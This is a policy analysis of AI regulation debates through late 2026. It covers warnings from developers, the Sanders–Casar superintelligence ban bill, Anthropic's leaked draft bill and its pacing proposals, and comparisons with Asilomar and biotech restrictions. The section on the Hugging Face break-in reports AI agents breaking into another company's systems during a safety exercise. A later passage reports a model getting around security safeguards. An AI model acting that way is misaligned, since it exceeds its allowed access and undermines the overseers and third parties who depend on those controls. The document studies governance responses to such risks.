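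The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

Developers also made forecasts, which legislators found easier to quote. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate), a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

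The bill's findings begin with warnings from the industry. A summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a line from Amodei's January essay that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". No other measure of the period so plainly uses developers' own words as a reason to stop them. However, Sanders had called for a halt to data centres in December 2025, a month before the essay appeared, so the essay gave him a better argument for a bill he already wanted.

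### What the first laws responded to

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew attention to general-purpose models, the European Parliament added duties for their developers to its version. Two committees approved that version on 11 May 2023, five days before Altman testified and also before the extinction statement, so neither can explain their decision. The pause letter may have had a small influence, since the members drafting the Act referred to it that April when they asked for a world summit on AI.

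Europe has since both loosened and tightened the Act. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay is weak evidence of how seriously Europe takes warnings about frontier models. The same amendment banned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and apps that make fake nude images of people, both from 2 December 2026. Legislators introduced these bans in response to harm that identifiable victims had already suffered.

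President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

California came closer to strict rules. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued those who broke the rules and caused a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, helped to write the bill, and its political arm was one of the official sponsors.

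The companies whose leaders had signed that statement disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, saying the federal government should set such rules. After lawmakers adopted amendments Anthropic had asked for, the company concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

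Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and legislators based SB 53 partly on their report. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but not to get permission before releasing a model. New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

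Lawmakers wrote separate rules to protect children. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. Its sponsor, Steve Padilla, cited teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot. As with Europe's ban on nude-image apps, grieving or injured families influenced legislators more than developers' forecasts did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

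During a safety exercise in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he still gave the incident as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

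Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had already announced "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September to ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 September, Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that a British bill had the same aim, amid fears of powerful systems escaping human control.

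Amodei's essay came out around 12 September, too late to have prompted either bill, but Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that lawmakers responded to it by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar unveiled their full bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) discussed it alongside calls from industry and government for a pause. In *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Barrett (2026) noted that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Employees of several AI companies went further than their employers and endorsed the ban. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome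 of the current path.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than outperforming the best humans at virtually everything.

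Reason found that the text goes further and would outlaw existing frontier models. The bill would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate such research. Reason opposes the bill, but its conclusion follows from what the sponsors wrote. A court might interpret the trait more narrowly.

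Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast that this bill might attract Republicans. In early November he posted "Ban RSI". A day earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Given the timing, the estimate may well have prompted Casar's post. But it probably changed his emphasis more than his aims, because the September bill already covered AI that automates research.

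The break-in also led California to sue OpenAI under existing law. The state filed the suit on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

### A voluntary accord

According to Cappelletti, Trump was still resisting calls for more oversight in late September, which put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

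The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline will not have broken the law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

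It is unclear whether the developers' warnings produced the accord. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The order of events is consistent with Amodei having influenced the accord. But the White House was negotiating with companies whose leaders had just asked for guardrails, so the accord may only record what those companies were already prepared to do.

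### Data centres, the elections and industry money

On 3 November voters imposed limits that the White House had not, siding against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity and other utility bills, water use and air pollution.

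Warnings about extinction therefore had little to do with these votes, and a town that rejects a data centre does not stop a company from training a model elsewhere. But the votes do give politicians who fear AI for other reasons a popular cause. Axios pointed out that Sanders and Bannon already agreed about data centres, and Sanders's March bill would pause construction everywhere until Congress passed safeguards for AI itself.

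Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). These issues are closer to voters' daily lives than superintelligence, although developers' forecasts contributed to the alarm about jobs.

AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules.

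The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, donors on both sides got less for their money than they had hoped. Transformer also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

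### Amodei's plan for a speed limit

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, four weeks after the election. The prospect of legislation may have prompted the essay, as much as the essay might now prompt legislation. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally;
- government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models;
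- every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators;
- a new, significantly more capable model could not help to improve its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days;
- the government would help to set the overall pace of development.

He also wanted the government to have a defined procedure for blocking the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In his September essay he had dismissed the 2023 pause letter for a different reason, saying the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

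Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), the company used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and moved over 100 staff to safety work. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the minimum its CEO, Amodei, wants Congress to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

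Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time.

How much time would any of this gain? Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, made estimates with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these medians:

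| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The last figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the 14-day legal waiting period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. They still suggest that the waiting period matters more than the six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial".

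### How others received the plan

Supporters of a ban mostly thought the plan did too little. Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Lifland supported the assessments, tests and embedded evaluators and called the waiting period promising. But he thinks that making AI safe will take many years and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei expects the right choices to make the risks "very small" and relies less on international agreement. Much of their disagreement about policy stems from how hard they think the technical problem is, which no one can settle yet.

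The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules, made a different objection. Amodei says that a leading company can move its rivals towards safer practices, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate" and therefore thinks they do not justify speeding up the field.

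Opponents of regulation were no more receptive. In the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" and said Amodei was once again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Reason objected mainly that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do, before they had done any harm. The same objection could be made against a waiting period, though it would delay one use of a model, while the bill would outlaw the model itself.

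### Alarm, marketing or self-interest

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain). Some evidence supports each accusation, and some supports the simpler view that developers are frightened.

Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed and when he had little to gain from it. Employees who endorse a ban have the least obvious reason to pretend, because they are asking Congress to end part of their own work. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around security safeguards, according to Lotz. The companies' sacrifices are weaker evidence of sincerity, however, because they have been small. Lifland's estimate of two to three days suggests that Anthropic lost little progress by postponing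 pre-training, though it did accept some commercial risk.

A warning can also serve as an advertisement, because a product that might endanger humanity must be powerful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market while Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf added in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. The sale went ahead in November. The shares rose about 8% on the morning of the second essay, but the week before they had fallen below their initial offering price of $83. One morning's trading cannot show that investors were rewarding the warning.

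Marketing explains vague warnings about powerful AI better than it explains specific proposals. Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them, which an advertiser would want to avoid. Sanders, for example, used Amodei's words to argue against building the data centres Anthropic depends on. Self-interest is harder to rule out for Musk, who signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Critics could reasonably suspect that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up.

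Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and the following month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act's demands on its models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The change fits a company that supports regulation in general but resists the rules closest to being adopted, though it might also reflect new evidence or a new president.

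In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Politico embarrassed Anthropic on 16 October by publishing a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators.

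Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill made AI safety advocates "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and that passing a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the company, long known for promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

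Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that congressional offices had wanted the framework written as a bill. He said the draft left out things the company wants in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain everything its authors want, but objected that this one would become the starting point for compromise.

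Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei took a tougher line in public. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. In 2025 he had opposed an attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, so the essay was closer to his earlier position than the draft was. The backlash probably helped bring Anthropic back to that position, since the company had promised to revise the bill.

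The evidence suggests that Anthropic both fears the technology and is self-interested about the rules. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but still did not want him to set the pace. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but Karpf answered that bankers listen to those officials because the government can punish the bank.

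## How far the earlier cases apply to frontier AI

Lawyers, campaigners and treaty drafters all cite the Asilomar conference of 1975 when they argue about AI, but they draw different conclusions from it.

### Asilomar as a precedent

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the conference to counter the claim that regulation would keep safety researchers away from the advanced models they need to study. Biologists paused, matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, and then did decades of important research "without a single documented public health incident". This is good evidence that controls need not ruin a field, but weaker evidence that they kept anyone safe, because, as Grace concluded, the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent.

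Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also concludes that oversight and innovation are compatible, and recommends "speed bumps" for AI rather than a complete pause. The article claims that Congress was preparing strict rules in case the conference failed, but the bills to regulate the research came more than a year later.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, argued that "society has hit pause on other technologies" and could do so again. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explained that the letter asked only a very small number of developers to stop. Other technologies have been paused, but most of the pauses that worked came from people who expected to resume soon and did not fear that a rival would overtake them.

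Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt. They cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists "may voluntarily agree to research prohibitions" when they face new threats they are not sure they can contain. Asilomar does show this, but the biologists gave up only a few experiments. The treaty would forbid research into better general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, which would end many researchers' main work. As well as voluntary restraint, the proposal relies on penalties, interviews with researchers and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues also cite a programme that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs after the Cold War.

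### The Asilomar AI principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar itself. It produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the original conference's narrow, expert-led process. They make three objections:

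- The principles promoted longtermism, a view that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future, and drew attention away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination.
- The public could read the results but had no say in the agenda, and leading critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent.
- People with a financial interest in AI helped to set the terms for governing it.

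They can quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference, on the last point. In 2008 he advised scientists at public institutions to work with the public early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Several of the 1975 organisers had met at Asilomar again in 2000, this time with philosophers, lawyers and officials. The participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited genetics, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts and opinion had polarised, both of which are also true of AI.

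Blue and Hogan are right that the process was narrow. Their claim about industry control fits the 2017 principles better than the institute's later campaigns. In the pause letter, the institute asked companies to stop valuable work, and in the 2025 statement it made public support a condition for lifting a ban. Talk of extinction probably did not crowd out attention to present harms, since legislators passed rules on companion chatbots and fake nude images during that debate.

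### Backlash, disaster and alarm that backfires

Some people expect the public to restrict AI whatever the experts propose. If AI put enough people out of work or caused enough outrage, working on it could become shameful, and researchers and investors might leave without any new law. Cloning offers limited support for this idea. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, asked why nobody had announced a new effort to clone a baby, even though many countries had never banned it and scientists had had solid proof for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos. Stigma may be part of the answer, but a cloner would also have had few customers, while AI companies have a great many.

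Others expect restriction to follow a disaster. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post, compares a future AI disaster to the Three Mile Island accident, which led to strict regulation of nuclear power. It predicts a stronger reaction than the one to COVID-19 because the public would have a company to blame. People who replied were less sure. One imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts blamed on AI and others on terrorists or an accident, with the cause still disputed a year later. Another pointed out that military nuclear programmes had largely escaped the tighter regulation.

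The post also argued that American gain-of-function laboratories had escaped restriction after the pandemic because COVID-19 had not come from them. The 2026 funding ban has made that argument out of date. The ban suggests that disputed blame can be enough to bring about a restriction, though this one took more than five years and a change of administration.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that warnings about AI have backfired because telling people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful inspired some of them to build it. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and months later helped found OpenAI. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by an organisation that warned about AI.

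These connections show that warnings helped particular companies to start, but others might have built similar systems anyway. Recombinant DNA is a small precedent, since a newspaper article about the research led Stanford to apply for a patent.

Landau-Taylor also predicts that if the US government became convinced of AI's importance, it would develop AI for military use rather than halt it. The biological cases are a poor test of this prediction because none of the four techniques promised a state such a large advantage over its rivals.

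### Where AI differs from the biological fields

| Factor | The four biological fields | Frontier AI | Likely effect on restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments for much of the work, but not for cloning a child | Private companies | A funding ban would achieve little |
| Number of developers | From a few groups to hundreds of laboratories | A few companies | Monitoring is easier, but each company could gain a great deal by breaking a pause |
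| Moving abroad | Fairly easy for a small laboratory | Hard for a large data centre, easy for a finished model | Limits on training are easier to enforce than limits on use |
| Source of danger | Particular experiments | General capability | A law can hardly forbid the danger and leave everything else alone |
| Body able to set rules | NIH and the FDA | No US agency that licenses models | Most binding federal rules need a new statute |
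| People using the product | Few or none when the dispute began | A large part of the public | A ban on existing products would meet wide resistance |
| Rival states | Little open competition | The United States and China | Each government fears restraining only itself |

The most important difference may be the source of the danger. The biologists at Asilomar could rate one kind of experiment at a time, though even that was hard to do fairly. Berg observed that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. AI developers cannot divide up their work so easily, since a model that is good at finding security flaws can help people both repair software and attack it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before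 it is trained.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in AI. The San Francisco researchers who broke the NIH rules in 1977 destroyed their clones. A leading open model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) take up about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, concludes that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

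Competition between countries gives opponents of regulation an argument that they seldom had in biology. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri replies that leads in AI are too short to justify the sacrifice, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But the small gap also supports the case against regulation, since a country with a short lead would soon lose it if it stopped alone.

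Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets 12 months from a model in which the trailing country starts six months behind. Catching up takes longer than the initial gap because the trailing country at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and has less to copy as the gap closes. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that a long pause would need an agreement between the two countries.

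Such an agreement would have to seem fair to both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes lessons that scholars draw from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One is that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that locks in another country's technological advantage.

### Chips, algorithms and time

Governments could enforce some limits on AI more easily than limits on biology. Many laboratories own the equipment to edit an embryo or alter a virus, while training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

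Scher and colleagues would use this concentration to enforce their treaty. Countries would keep any group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. They would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some well-known models of 2025 had already exceeded. People could keep using existing models, which would reduce resistance to a ban.

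The main objection is that better algorithms will make such limits less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now needs 100 times as much computing as the treaty allows, developers could train it within the limit after a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate.

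For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to enforce limits on research as well as on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough that inspectors might be able to follow them. But algorithms are much easier to hide than data centres, and interviewing people would be of little use if AI did the research. New methods of training a model across many small sites, or of improving it by running it for longer, could also weaken limits on large training runs.

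A pause may also become harder to keep as it goes on. In Gan's model, two countries freeze their AI but keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. The other country would have less time to respond and would need to spend more on monitoring. In the main example, the time the country that is behind would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after a two-year pause, and the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement isn't worth its cost even at the start.

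These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on assumed values, including a doubling of computing power every six months. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted offers a partial remedy by letting its governing council limit the production of new chips.

### A warning with a ready proposal

If the heads of several AI companies warned of an imminent danger and published a draft law on the same day, the cases of recombinant DNA and mirror life suggest that they would get part of what they asked for, but the debate probably wouldn't be quiet. By 1977, Berg hardly had time for research, and James Watson was calling the recombinant DNA moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

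NIH was able to turn the Asilomar statement into rules at once. No American agency could do the same for frontier models, so the first result would probably be voluntary commitments, followed by a law on testing and reporting. We are moderately confident of this because California's SB 53 and the White House accord already fit the pattern. It is much less certain that Congress would limit the pace of development, since scientists in the earlier fields never asked for a limit on the pace of their most profitable work. A ready draft can also hurt whoever wrote it if it looks too lenient, as Anthropic's did in October.

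### An announcement of intent to build superintelligence

Richard Seed surprised people by saying he would clone a human being. An AI company could hardly cause the same surprise, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already say they aim to exceed human performance (Barnett and Scher, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). No government had responded with a ban by December 2026. An announcement would have to add something new, such as a date a few months away and a demonstration that made it credible.

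Seed's case suggests that legislators would then revive stalled bills and that existing agencies would claim more authority, as the FDA did. A federal ban would be less likely. The cloning bills failed largely because they also covered research cloning, which remained in dispute after the uproar over Seed faded. A 2009 bill against both reproductive and research cloning, written by a Democrat, had 60 Republican cosponsors but only two Democratic ones, and it never reached a vote, according to The New Atlantis. An earlier bill tried to compromise by banning cloning done with the intent to implant the embryo. A similar rule for AI, based on intent, would be hard to enforce because a company could say it was only building a better programming assistant.

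This prediction deserves little confidence. A leading AI company would be far more believable than Seed, who had no laboratory, and might frighten legislators more. It would also have investors, customers and allies in government, none of which Seed had.

### A serious accident

A large accident that investigators could trace to one company would probably lead to restrictions within months, especially if a draft law already existed. The *Exxon Valdez* spill and the laboratory accidents of 2014 support this. The break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage, had not produced a federal statute by December 2026.

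It is harder to predict whether the restrictions would address the cause. The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014 did not, and NIH's suspensions in 2025 included tuberculosis research. Rules written after an AI accident could similarly hinder safety research or exempt the military. Barnett and Scher also describe a future in which the US government takes over AI development to stay ahead of other countries. An accident could push the government toward a takeover if officials blamed private companies for carelessness but still wanted the technology.

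An accident seems the most likely of the three scenarios to produce binding rules quickly. But the evidence comes from few cases, and a minor or disputed accident might change very little.

### Choices for developers, campaigners and legislators

Developers who want rules they can accept have good reason to publish a specific proposal alongside a warning and to make a visible sacrifice themselves. The rules also need to cover most of the risky work, because a review system that covers almost nothing, like the virology framework of 2017, will not reassure anyone after an accident. Outside critics should help write the rules, since people objected for decades to the narrow agenda of 1975. A company that pauses alone cannot expect its rivals to follow, so it may need to support monitoring that binds them too. It should also expect opponents to quote its most dramatic forecasts.

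Advocates of a ban could draft its text before the next surge of public attention and keep it separate from disputes over products that people already use. They need to say what would end the ban and who would decide. Landau-Taylor objects that campaigners for a pause never explain why a delay would lead to wiser decisions. Tying the end of the ban to a defined task, such as passing an agreed safety test, would partly answer that objection. Waiting for a disaster is risky even for those who think one would help their cause, because the means of enforcement may disappear first. Barnett warns that chips may spread too widely or algorithms improve too much before any clear sign appears.

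Legislators who have not decided between regulation and a ban can still keep both options open. Barnett recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware. He expects the cost today to be fairly small. Opponents of a halt may still object because, as he acknowledges, largely the same system could slow or stop AI development.

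If legislators choose regulation, they should give an agency a clear procedure for revising the rules, which the first NIH guidelines lacked. If they choose a ban, they will have to define the forbidden systems more clearly than the virology policy defines a "substantial risk", and find a way to check that other countries are stopping too. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite distrusting each other, so such checks are possible. AI inspectors would have a harder job because they would be monitoring software, which people can copy.
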